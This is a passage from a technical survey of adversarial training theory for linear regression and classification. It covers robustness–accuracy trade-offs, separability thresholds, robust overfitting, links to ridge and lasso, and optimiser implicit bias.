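Adversarial training is harder to analyse than ordinary training because the dual norm appears in every term of the loss and couples all the coordinates of w. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, describe this as a new difficulty specific to robust training. They treat the dual norm as a separate variable, which leaves a min-max problem over eight scalars for ℓ∞ attacks. This problem has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it quickly.

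### The trade-off curve in linear regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, applied the method to regression, where the label is a number. Each label is ⟨w⋆, x⟩ plus Gaussian noise, the inputs are standard Gaussian, and the attack has an ℓ2 budget of ε. Standard risk is the average squared error on new inputs, and adversarial risk is the same average under attack. Both are divided by d to keep them finite in the limit. Let σ² be the noise variance divided by d. Then

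standard risk = σ² + ‖w − w⋆‖₂²/d.

An attack increases the absolute error on every input by ε‖w‖₂. Squaring and averaging gives

adversarial risk = S + ε²‖w‖₂²/d + 2√(2/π) ε √S ‖w‖₂/√d,

where S is the standard risk and √(2/π), about 0.8, is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian number.

The two risks conflict. Standard risk is lowest at w = w⋆, but adversarial risk also rewards small weights. Javanmard and colleagues asked how low one risk can go for a given value of the other, with unlimited data and computing power. They proved that the best weights are always a shrunken copy of the teacher, w⋆ divided by 1 + γ, where γ depends on how much importance one attaches to each risk. For the case they plotted, with a noise level of σ = 1, teacher entries with a mean square of 1 and a test budget of 0.5, the formulas give these values:

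| Weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| w⋆ | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 w⋆ | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 w⋆ | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 w⋆ | 1.56 | 1.83 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The optimal trade-off curve runs from the first row to the third. Along its first part, shrinking the weights by a quarter removes most of the avoidable adversarial risk and raises the standard risk by only 6%. Shrinking the weights more than in the third row makes both risks worse.

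A learner with finite data doesn't know w⋆ and can't reach this curve. Javanmard and colleagues computed what adversarial training achieves. They fixed the test budget at 0.5, varied the training budget, and obtained a curve for each sample ratio α by solving a min-max problem over five scalars. Simulations with 1,000 features were close to the predictions. The curves for finite α lie above the optimal one and approach it as α grows. They also proved that for every point on the optimal curve, there is a training budget with which adversarial training attains both risks as α goes to infinity. In this model, a penalty could therefore improve on well-tuned adversarial training only when data are limited.

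The effect of adversarial training on standard risk also depends on α. When there were fewer data points than features, a small or moderate training budget reduced the standard risk, and the reduction was steeper as α approached 1. Ordinary least squares needs very large weights to fit the noise when α is close to 1, and the term ε‖w‖₂ penalises them. With ten data points per feature, the standard risk barely changed at first and then rose quickly as the budget increased.

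The standard risk of least squares peaks when the number of features per data point, 1/α, is near 1, where the model becomes just able to fit its training data exactly. The risk falls again as 1/α increases further, a pattern called double descent. The peak remains under adversarial training, but a larger budget moves it to larger values of 1/α.

### Separable and non-separable data

In classification, a model that gets every training point right can lower its loss further just by scaling up its weights. The theory therefore has to treat two cases separately. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, whose paper appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2022, call the training data robustly separable if some w satisfies

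yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖* > 0 for every training point.

An equivalent condition is that some weight vector with a dual norm of at most 1/ε gives every point a margin above 1. A stronger attack lowers this limit and makes separation harder.

For Gaussian mixtures, they proved that separability changes abruptly at a threshold α*. Below it, the data are robustly separable with a probability that tends to 1, and above it with a probability that tends to 0. The threshold depends on the average reach, in a random direction, of a set of weights with limited dual norm. Rademacher complexity is a similar average, with coin flips in place of the random direction. For ℓ2 attacks whose budget is a fraction ε₀ of V = ‖μ‖₂, the threshold is

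α* = 1 / min over t of E[((ε₀√(1 + t²) − t)V + √(1 + t²) z)₊²],

where z is a standard Gaussian number, E is the average over it, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. If V = 1, a linear classifier can separate up to about 3.7 points per feature without an attack. With ε₀ = 0.5, this falls to about 1.5.

Below the threshold, the training loss can approach zero in many directions, and the optimiser determines which one training finds. Gradient descent converges to the direction that maximises the robust margin relative to the ℓ2 norm of the weights. The effect of this choice depends on the attack.

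An ℓ2 attack with budget ε subtracts ε from the margin divided by ‖w‖₂, for every w. This doesn't change which direction is best, so adversarial training finds the same classifier as ordinary training. Clean accuracy therefore stays the same as ε grows, until the data are no longer separable under the attack.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, the amount subtracted is ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which depends on the direction of w and is smaller for sparse weights. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that clean accuracy falls as ε grows under this attack. They drew the entries of μ from a Gaussian distribution, so the class centre was dense, and favouring sparse weights probably moves the classifier away from it.

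Above the threshold, adversarial training has either a unique finite solution or solutions that all have the same accuracies. In this regime, a larger ℓ2 budget improved clean accuracy at every sample ratio in the experiments, which used 400 features and averaged 100 trials per point. A larger ℓ∞ budget improved clean accuracy up to a turning point that depended on α, then reduced it.

When the training and test attacks were equally strong, robust accuracy always fell as the ℓ2 budget grew. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it fell at first, but for some sample ratios it rose again over a range of larger budgets.

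The ℓ2 case also shows that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. With ‖w‖* equal to ‖w‖₂, the robust accuracy of a mixture classifier simplifies to Φ(⟨w, μ⟩/‖w‖₂ − ε). Clean and robust accuracy then both increase with ⟨w, μ⟩/‖w‖₂, so the same direction maximises both. If ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.5, weights that point exactly along μ have a clean accuracy of 84% and a robust accuracy of 69%. Weights whose correlation with μ is 0.8 do worse on both, at 79% and 62%. In regression, the conflict arose because smaller weights reduce the damage from an attack, but a classifier's predictions don't depend on the size of its weights. Under an ℓ∞ attack, robust accuracy also depends on the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, so a conflict becomes possible again.

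### More data and larger training budgets

Taheri and colleagues covered Gaussian mixtures and labels generated by a teacher vector, and allowed different attack budgets in training and testing. Their main experiments used mixtures with 200 features, ℓ∞ attacks and the hinge loss, with results averaged over 20 runs. More data reduced both clean and robust error, with a sharp drop just after the separability threshold. They found no double descent at any budget they tried, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found none in their setting. The peak in the regression results therefore seems to depend on the squared loss rather than being a general feature of adversarial training.

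For ℓ2 attacks, Taheri and colleagues proved that the robust error converges to the lowest that any classifier could achieve as α goes to infinity. This holds for any training and test budgets between 0 and 1 when the class centre has length 1, and even for a training budget of zero. The error converges because the best direction under an ℓ2 attack is the same for every budget, which also removed the conflict above, and unlimited data are enough to find that direction.

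When data were limited, the training budget that gave the lowest robust error was usually larger than the test budget, and the fewer the data, the larger it was. Training against attacks larger than 0.5 is therefore often the better defence against attacks of size 0.5. One explanation is that the perturbation term acted as a penalty. The explicit penalty in these experiments was very weak, so a larger training budget was the main way to restrain the weights, and more restraint is needed when data are scarce. If this is right, a better penalty might provide some of the same benefit, but the experiments did not test this.

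At very small sample ratios, the training budget had almost no effect on clean error. At moderate ratios above the separability threshold, a small budget reduced clean error, and at large ratios adversarial training increased it. The loss of clean accuracy that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi saw on separable data under ℓ∞ attacks therefore varies with the sample ratio.

### The norm of the penalty stayed fixed

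All three papers varied the budget and the amount of data, and the two on classification also varied the norm of the attack, but none varied the norm of the penalty. The regression analysis and the 2022 *Annals* paper used no penalty, although in the latter gradient descent favoured small ℓ2 norms when the data were separable. Taheri and colleagues used a squared ℓ2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 in their main experiments. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the explicit or implicit regularisation therefore favoured small ℓ2 norms rather than the small ℓ1 norms supported by the generalisation bounds.

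Taheri and colleagues remarked that their analysis extends easily to other convex penalties, and Vilucchio and colleagues later derived equations for a broad class of them. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi left open what the best possible trade-off is at a fixed sample ratio, and whether any form of adversarial training achieves it.

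## Interpolation and penalties in adversarial training (2020–2023)

Neural networks usually keep improving on new data even after they fit every training example. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training breaks this pattern. They trained a network on CIFAR10 against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. Its robust error on test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while its robust error on the training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on four image datasets and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, robust test error under an ℓ∞ attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

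Early stopping avoids most of the damage. With it, plain adversarial training reached a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES, a more elaborate method based on their decomposition of robust error. That result used test images to choose the stopping point, but in a separate experiment 1,000 held-out training images worked almost as well.

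Explicit penalties were less effective than early stopping. In experiments with a ResNet18 network, early stopping gave a robust error of 46.9%, while training to the end gave 53.0% with the best ℓ1 penalty and 55.2% with the best ℓ2 penalty. Penalties strong enough to remove the overfitting also stopped the network from fitting the data well. Larger networks had lower robust error but still got worse with long training, so network size did not explain the overfitting.

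Rice and colleagues did not find the cause of the overfitting they observed. Theorists have since found related kinds of overfitting in linear models, where they can calculate the effect of a penalty.

### Many more features than training points

Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, studied linear regression where d/n goes to infinity, so data are scarcer than in the proportional limit. The labels come from a teacher plus Gaussian noise, and the attack has a fixed ℓ2 budget. Let v² be the average squared label, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero. They proved that under gradient descent from zero weights, the adversarial training and test losses, each divided by v², go to 0 and 1 respectively. The model therefore fits the attacked training data almost perfectly but does no better on attacked new data than always predicting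 zero.

A rough calculation shows why. If the features are independent standard Gaussians, every input has length about √d, and any two inputs are nearly at right angles. The weights (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/d then reproduce the training labels almost exactly, and their squared length is about nv²/d. As this goes to zero, so does the perturbation term ε‖w‖₂, and adversarial training becomes almost the same as ordinary training. A new input is nearly at right angles to all the training inputs, so the model's prediction for it is close to zero.

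Xing and colleagues fixed this problem with an ℓ1 penalty. Their proof assumes that the features are independent with equal variance and that only s of the teacher's d weights are nonzero. Under these assumptions, adversarial training with the penalty is consistent, meaning that its robust error converges to the lowest any linear model can reach. The penalty's coefficient must shrink relative to v but stay above a multiple of v√(s log d/n), where n is the number of training points. So n has to be large compared with s log d rather than d. With ten relevant features out of 1,000, s log d is about 69.

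The attack in this result is ℓ2, which is its own dual norm, but the penalty that works is ℓ1. An ℓ2 penalty would fail because the best weights would always be a linear combination of the n training inputs, which can typically capture only a fraction n/d of the teacher's squared length. The ℓ1 penalty succeeds because it exploits the teacher's sparsity. Xing, Zhang and Cheng, in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, derived the best possible convergence rates for robust regression and also stressed the value of knowing that the teacher is sparse.

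Knowing that the teacher is sparse can mislead when features are correlated. Training should then aim for the weights with the lowest robust error, which differ from the teacher's and may be dense even if the teacher's are sparse. They stay sparse if the relevant features are uncorrelated with the irrelevant ones.

Xing and colleagues considered the overfitting they found different from that in deep networks because it comes from the high dimension of the inputs rather than the number of parameters.

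### Overfitting without noise

Noisy labels are an obvious reason not to fit the training data exactly. Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues (2021) showed in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that exact fitting can also hurt when every label is correct. They worked in the proportional limit with Gaussian inputs.

They train their regression model without attacks, using ridge regression (least squares with the explicit penalty λ‖w‖₂²). As λ goes to zero, the solution approaches the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that fit the data. At test time, the attacker can move an input by up to ε in ℓ2 norm, but only at right angles to the teacher, so the true label never changes.

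Let the teacher have length 1, and split the error in the weights into two parts. The parallel error A is the squared error along the teacher's direction, and the orthogonal error B is the squared length of everything else. On an unperturbed input, the prediction error is a Gaussian number with variance A + B. The attacker can increase its absolute value by ε√B, so

robust risk = A + B + ε²B + 2√(2/π) ε√(B(A + B)).

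Without an attack, the two errors count equally, and a ridge penalty does only harm, because it increases the parallel error by more than it reduces the orthogonal error. A large enough attack makes the orthogonal error so costly that some penalty is worthwhile. For four features per training point and a budget of 0.4, the asymptotic formulas give these values:

| Ridge penalty λ | Parallel error | Orthogonal error | Standard risk | Robust risk |
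|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Infinite (zero weights) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The interpolating weights have the lowest standard risk, but they do worse under attack than always predicting zero. The best penalty lowers the robust risk by about 6%. Donhauser and colleagues found that the best λ increases with the number of features per training point. Their simulations with 1,000 training points closely matched the formulas.

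The classification experiments used adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks, the logistic loss and an ℓ2 penalty. The teacher, which generated the labels, had a single nonzero weight. As the penalty goes to zero, the trained classifier approaches the one with the largest robust margin relative to its ℓ2 norm. Gradient descent without a penalty converges to the same classifier. In the main experiment, with 1,000 training points, 8,000 features and ε = 0.1, the trained model could classify every attacked training point correctly. Once it did, weakening the penalty much further substantially increased both clean and robust error. Stopping gradient descent early prevented this increase as effectively as a penalty did.

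Donhauser and colleagues still found overfitting when they repeated the experiment with training perturbations that cannot cross the true boundary. They ran this test because the original attacks could add noise. About 8% of the training points lie so close to the boundary that a perturbation of 0.1 can carry them across it, where their labels are wrong. They also used Gordon's theorem to derive exact limits for both errors, and these again favoured a positive penalty.

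They conjectured that the ℓ2 penalty helps by making the classifier sparser, and their simulations supported this. This is an odd effect for an ℓ2 penalty, but we can see how it arises when the penalty is very strong. The weights and margins are then small, and the logistic loss is nearly linear in the margin. Training therefore maximises the average margin minus ε‖w‖₁, within a small ℓ2 ball. The solution is proportional to the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ over the training set, with each entry moved towards zero by ε and set to zero if it would change sign. In the main experiment, the average is about 0.8 for the one relevant feature, while the averages for the others are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Moving them towards zero by ε = 0.1 removes all but about a dozen of the 7,999 irrelevant features.

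The ℓ∞ attack causes the sparsity, and the ℓ2 penalty only keeps the margins small enough for the attack term to matter. Without the penalty, training keeps increasing the smallest margin. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so giving each one a large margin requires many small weights on irrelevant features.

Donhauser and colleagues also trained shallow neural networks to tell 1s from 3s in a version of MNIST that they had cleaned to minimise label noise. Early-stopped networks were more robust than those trained to convergence. This suggests that noise is not the only cause of robust overfitting in neural networks, though the cleaned data may still contain a few ambiguous digits.

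### The perturbation term under squared loss

In regression, we can write down exactly what kind of penalty an attack creates. Let rᵢ = yᵢ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ be the residual of training point i. The attack increases its absolute value by ε‖w‖*, so adversarial training minimises

the average of (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖*)².

Expanding the square gives three terms:

average of rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖* × (average of |rᵢ|) + ε²‖w‖*².

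The first term of the loss is ordinary least squares. The second is a penalty on the dual norm of the weights, and its strength is proportional to the average absolute residual. This penalty shrinks as the fit improves, leaving only the third term, a weaker penalty when ε is small. Ribeiro and colleagues used this form of the loss to determine when adversarial training gives the same weights as older methods.

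A single training point shows what happens when the second term shrinks. Let x have length 1 and label 1, let the attack be ℓ2, and write the weights as w = ax. The loss is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)², and for a between 0 and 1 the bracket equals 1 − (1 − ε)a. If ε is below 1, this decreases until a = 1, where the model fits the point exactly. If ε is above 1, the best choice is a = 0, so the solution jumps at ε = 1. Ridge regression on the same point gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which approaches an exact fit only as λ goes to zero.

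With more features than training points, many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Their residuals are all zero, so the loss is ε²‖w‖*², and the best of them is the minimum-norm interpolator, the one with the smallest dual norm. The remaining question is whether it pays to leave some residuals above zero. Let aᵢ be the rate at which the smallest possible norm changes as label yᵢ changes. Leaving a small residual t on point i can then reduce the norm by |aᵢ|t, and it changes the loss by approximately

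2ε‖w‖* t (1/n − ε|aᵢ|).

This is never negative if ε is at most 1/(n max|aᵢ|). Since the loss is convex, no other weights can then do better. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm interpolator solves the training problem for every budget up to this threshold and for none above it. In a simulation with 60 training points and 200 features, the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted budget. The errors of ridge regression and the lasso (least squares with an ℓ1 penalty) approached zero gradually.

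For an ℓ2 attack and Gaussian inputs with many more features (d) than training points (n), the threshold is roughly √(d/n) times the typical label size v, divided by the largest absolute label. With 100 training points, 10,000 features and a largest label of 2.5v, the threshold is about 4, while a typical input has a length of 100. The dependence on d/n also explains the failure that Xing and colleagues found. If d/n grows fast enough, the threshold eventually exceeds any fixed attack budget, and adversarial training then gives the same weights as ordinary least squares started from zero.

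Below the threshold, a larger training budget has no effect, but the norm of the attack determines which interpolator training selects. Training against ℓ2 attacks selects the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm, and training against ℓ∞ attacks selects the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. If the training attacks are ℓ2 but the test attacks are ℓ∞, Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the damage grows with √d.

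### Ridge regression and the lasso

Above the threshold, adversarial training can give the same weights as ridge regression or the lasso. Suppose that the labels are positive, that every feature averages zero over the training set, and that the weights are small enough for every prediction to stay below its label. All the residuals are then positive, so the average absolute residual is just the average residual. The predictions average zero, which makes this equal to the average label ȳ, whatever the weights are. The loss becomes

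average of rᵢ² + 2εȳ‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*².

This objective is least squares plus a penalty that increases with the dual norm. Each solution under an ℓ∞ attack is also a lasso solution for some λ, and each solution under an ℓ2 attack is a ridge solution for some λ. No simple formula relates the attack budget to λ. However, adversarial training sets all the weights to exactly zero once the budget is large enough, while ridge regression never does so at a finite λ.

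Labels are not usually all positive, but Ribeiro and colleagues showed that a similar relation holds approximately when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. In their tests on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso followed almost the same paths as the budget or λ varied.

### A budget that adapts to the noise

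The best λ for the lasso depends on the noise. If the noise in the labels doubles, λ must double too, and the noise level is usually unknown. The square-root lasso avoids this by minimising √(average of rᵢ²) + λ‖w‖₁. Squaring this objective doesn't change which weights are best, and gives

average of rᵢ² + 2λ‖w‖₁ × √(average of rᵢ²) + λ²‖w‖₁².

This is the loss of ℓ∞ adversarial training, except that the middle term contains the root-mean-square residual instead of the average absolute residual. For Gaussian residuals, the two differ only by a factor of about 0.8. In both methods, doubling the noise roughly doubles the residuals and therefore the strength of the penalty, even if ε and λ stay the same.

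Ribeiro and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. Let zᵢ be the noise in label i. If the ℓ∞ budget satisfies

ε > 3‖z₁x₁ + … + zₙxₙ‖∞ / (|z₁| + … + |zₙ|),

then the average squared difference between the learned and true scores on the training inputs is at most

8ε‖w⋆‖₁ (average of |zᵢ| + 10ε‖w⋆‖₁).

For features of magnitude at most M, a budget proportional to M√(log d/n) is enough to satisfy the condition with high probability. This budget does not depend on the noise variance, because rescaling the noise changes the condition's numerator and denominator by the same factor. The corresponding λ for the lasso is also proportional to the noise level.

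With noisy labels and enough data, this budget lies above the interpolation threshold, meaning it is too large for the model to fit the training labels exactly. A model that interpolates reproduces the noise along with the signal, so its squared error on the true scores equals the noise variance and does not fall as n grows. The bound on this error does fall as n grows, so with enough data an interpolating model would violate it.

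The noise vector in the condition is unknown in practice, so Ribeiro and colleagues replaced it with a random Gaussian vector. They used the resulting budget to predict a trait of wheat plants from their genes. The predictions were about as good as those of a lasso tuned by cross-validation, which fits the model many times on different parts of the data.

The guarantee applies to clean inputs, so its budget reflects how much shrinkage the noise requires. This need not equal the attacker's budget. In the experiments, training with the attacker's budget did not always give the lowest error under attack. Taheri and colleagues had found the same for classification.

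### General norms with unlimited data

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, considered attacks in any norm and Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. They left sampling error aside and asked which weights a learner should choose if it knew the teacher. If S is the standard risk of w, its adversarial risk is

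S + ε²‖w‖*² + 2√(2/π) ε‖w‖*√S.

Javanmard and colleagues had used the ℓ2 version. The last term makes the formula hard to minimise for other norms, but it is never more than 0.8 times the sum of the first two. Dropping it therefore gives a simpler problem:

minimise (w − w⋆)ᵀΣ(w − w⋆) + ε²‖w‖*².

The solution has an adversarial risk at most 1.8 times the lowest possible. This is the clearest argument for the dual norm in regression, because it holds for every attack norm and covariance matrix and also gives the penalty strength, ε². Another norm could still reduce the risk by up to that factor, and by more when data is limited, since the learner also has to estimate the teacher.

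Dohmatob and Scetbon proved that a learner who can tolerate the standard risk of these weights loses no robustness, up to constant factors. A learner who needs a lower standard risk can use a penalty weaker than ε², but the adversarial risk will be higher.

Accurate linear models can do worse under an ℓ∞ attack than a model that always predicts zero. For example, a noiseless linear teacher might have 10,000 independent features with a standard deviation of 0.01, and give 1,000 of them a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of zero. Always predicting zero then gives a squared error of 0.1, with or without an attack. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.001, a tenth of a feature's standard deviation, shifts the teacher's own predictions by 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so the teacher's adversarial risk is 1. Any linear model that explains at least three quarters of the variation in the labels has an ℓ1 norm of at least 500,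 so its adversarial risk is at least 0.25, compared with 0.1 for predicting zero.

### When an extra penalty still helps

In regression, the perturbation term already acts as a penalty in the dual norm, so a second penalty in that norm is useful mainly when the perturbation budget is too small. With n = 1,000 training points and d = 1,000 features of magnitude around 1, controlling the noise requires an ℓ∞ budget of at least the order of √((log d)/n), or about 0.08. If the expected attack is only 0.01, training against it gives little protection from the noise. Training with a larger budget or adding an ℓ1 penalty can correct this. The ℓ1 penalty has to be tuned to the noise level, while the larger budget does not, but the ℓ1 penalty doesn't weaken as the residuals shrink.

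If the attack is already large compared with √(log d/n), an ℓ1 penalty mostly adds unnecessary shrinkage. A penalty in another norm can still help by encoding prior knowledge about the teacher, as the ℓ1 penalty does for sparse teachers under ℓ2 attacks.

In classification, the perturbation term can stop limiting the weights altogether once the data are robustly separable. Donhauser and colleagues show experimentally that adding a penalty then helps by keeping the margins small, even if its norm is not the dual norm. They did not compare this penalty with an ℓ1 penalty.

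Early stopping can often replace a penalty, but it too favours solutions that are small in a particular norm. Scetbon and Dohmatob proved in *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) that gradient descent with early stopping is within a constant factor of the best possible robustness against ℓ2 attacks in linear regression. Against attacks measured in a feature-weighted norm, which counts changes in some directions more heavily than in others, it can be arbitrarily far from the best unless the data are first transformed to suit the attack.

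For deep networks, the evidence on penalties is mixed. Xing and colleagues added a small ℓ1 penalty to adversarial training on CIFAR10 with a large network. Robust accuracy rose from 50.3% to 54.3% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 61.8% to 63.1% under ℓ2 attacks, and clean accuracy rose by about two points in both cases. The larger gain under ℓ∞ attacks is expected because ℓ1 is the dual norm of ℓ∞, but Xing and colleagues did not try an ℓ2 penalty for comparison. Rice and colleagues found that combining early stopping with a penalty was not significantly better than early stopping alone. Some of the benefit of the ℓ1 penalty may therefore have come from reducing overfitting that early stopping would also have prevented.

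## Regularisation by the optimiser and the architecture (2020–2026)

On robustly separable data, the optimiser determines which classifier adversarial training produces. The earlier high-dimensional analyses of this case covered only gradient descent, which favours classifiers with a small ℓ2 norm. In 2024, Tsilivis and colleagues asked which classifiers other optimisers produce and how much the difference affects generalisation.

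### Steepest descent in a chosen norm

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of fixed ℓ2 length. If we measure the step in another norm, the best direction changes. Steepest descent with respect to a norm moves along

the v that minimises ⟨v, ∇L(w)⟩ over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1,

where ∇L(w) is the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss.

Suppose the gradient is (−3, −1), so raising either weight lowers the loss, and raising the first lowers it three times as fast. In the ℓ2 norm, the best step of a fixed length points along (3, 1), as in ordinary gradient descent. In the ℓ1 norm, the length is the sum of the absolute changes in the two weights, so the best step changes only the first weight and points along (1, 0). This is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight whose derivative is largest in magnitude. In the ℓ∞ norm, the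 length is the larger of the two absolute changes, so both weights can move by the full length and the best step points along (1, 1). This is sign descent, which uses only the signs of the derivatives.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that on separable data, without an attack, steepest descent approaches the classifier with the largest margin in the norm that defines its steps. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) added attacks but considered only gradient descent. Tsilivis and colleagues covered every combination of an ℓr optimiser and an ℓp attack.

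Their theorem assumes that the data are robustly separable. It uses the exponential loss, e to the power of minus the margin, and infinitely small steps, a limit called steepest flow. From any initial weights, the quantity

the smallest value of (yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖_p*) / ‖w‖_r over the training points

then converges to the largest value that any w can reach. Coordinate descent therefore finds the largest robust margin relative to the ℓ1 norm, and gradient descent the largest relative to the ℓ2 norm.

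The proof compares the fall in the loss with the distance the weights move. Let γ be the largest robust margin, and let u be a vector of ℓr norm 1 that attains it. Moving the weights along u raises the margin of point i at the rate yᵢ⟨u, xᵢ⟩. By the triangle inequality, the attack term grows no faster than ε‖u‖_p*, so every worst-case margin grows at a rate of at least yᵢ⟨u, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖u‖_p*, which is at least γ.

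If every worst-case margin grows at least at the rate γ, so does log(1/L), where L is the total loss. Steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast as a move along u of the same ℓr length. So log(1/L) rises by at least γ for every unit of distance travelled, and the path from the initial weights w₀ to w is at least as long as the straight line between them:

log(1/L(w)) ≥ γ‖w − w₀‖_r + log(1/L(w₀)).

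The total loss L is at least the loss of the worst point, so the smallest worst-case margin is at least log(1/L). We divide both sides by ‖w‖_r. The weights grow without limit as the loss approaches zero, so the initial weights stop mattering and the right-hand side tends to γ. No weights can have a larger robust margin than γ, so the left-hand side also tends to γ.

### How the attack and the optimiser combine

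The optimiser's norm and the dual norm of the attack both influence the final classifier. Li and colleagues noticed, for gradient descent, that the limiting direction also solves a problem in which the attack no longer appears in the constraints. For a general ℓr optimiser, the problem is to

minimise ‖w‖_r + λ‖w‖_p* subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training point.

The coefficient λ depends on the data and the budget, and we can work out its value. The smallest ℓr norm of any weights whose worst-case margins are all at least 1 is 1/γ. If some weights v have ordinary margins of at least 1, and ε‖v‖_p* is below 1, then v/(1 − ε‖v‖_p*) has worst-case margins of at least 1. Its ℓr norm is therefore at least 1/γ, which rearranges to

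‖v‖_r + (ε/γ)‖v‖_p* ≥ 1/γ,

with equality for the best weights. So λ = ε/γ. As the budget grows, ε rises and γ falls, and the dual norm of the attack gains influence over the optimiser's norm.

If the two norms are the same, the attack does not change the final direction. This holds for coordinate descent under ℓ∞ attacks and for gradient descent under ℓ2 attacks.

A single training point, x = (3, 1) with label +1, shows what happens when the norms differ. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the worst-case margin for non-negative weights is (3 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂. Gradient descent maximises this margin relative to the ℓ2 norm of the weights, so its weights point along (3 − ε, 1 − ε) when ε < 1. When ε ≥ 1, the attacker can cancel or reverse the second feature's contribution, so the best direction is (1, 0). Coordinate descent gives (1, 0) for every ε, because the first feature always adds more margin per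 unit of ℓ1 norm. A classifier with these weights withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation of this point smaller than 3, the most that any linear classifier can achieve.

| Training budget ε | w₂/w₁ under gradient descent | ℓ∞ budget that flips the point | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.67 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.9 | 0 | 3.00 | 29 |

Sign descent is the worst choice here. When ε is below 1, it gives both weights the same value, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2 can change the point's predicted class. Once ε exceeds 1, its direction jumps to (1, 0).

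### Robustness without adversarial training

In the first row of the table, gradient descent trains without an attack and does worse than coordinate descent. For plain training, the best optimiser depends on which attack the classifier will face. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, combined the 2018 theorem with a known result from robust optimisation, which equates the linear classifier with the largest margin to the one that withstands the largest attack on its training points. They obtained the following pairs:

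| Optimiser | Norm of the weights kept small | Attack that it withstands best |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |

With the matching optimiser, ordinary training on separable data gives the most robust classifier without computing attacks or choosing a perturbation budget. Adversarial training requires both, and Faghri and colleagues point out that it can miss the most robust classifier when its loss cannot reach zero. It may then misclassify one training point to increase confidence on the others.

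The guarantee covers only the training points, not accuracy on new inputs.

The architecture can also change the norm. Faghri and colleagues considered linear convolutional networks, which apply several filters in sequence and then a linear layer, so the whole network computes a linear function of its input. Gradient descent on the filters favours functions that depend on few frequencies. The trained network is therefore robust to perturbations whose largest Fourier coefficient is bounded, meaning that they contain only a limited amount of any one frequency.

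### Diagonal linear networks

Tsilivis and colleagues found a simpler architecture that turns the ℓ2 preference of gradient descent into an ℓ1 preference. A diagonal linear network computes

f(x) = ⟨u² − v², x⟩,

where the squares apply to each entry of the vectors u and v separately. The weight on feature j is wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². Every linear classifier can take this form, so the network can represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary linear model.

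Gradient descent on u and v favours small values of ‖u‖₂² + ‖v‖₂². For a given wⱼ, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when either uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|. Summing over the features gives ‖w‖₁, so keeping the parameters small in the ℓ2 norm keeps the weights small in the ℓ1 norm.

We can also see this in the individual steps. When vⱼ is negligible, the derivative of the loss with respect to uⱼ contains a factor of 2uⱼ, and a small change in uⱼ changes wⱼ by about 2uⱼ times as much. The weight wⱼ therefore changes at a rate proportional to its own size. Weights that are already large grow quickly and the others stay close to zero, which produces a sparse solution.

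However, the proof is incomplete because it relies on a 2022 theorem by Lyu and Zhu, which shows only that gradient descent converges to the direction of a KKT point. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be one, just as a flat spot on a curve need not be a minimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that in two-layer diagonal networks trained without attacks, such a point may not even be a local optimum.

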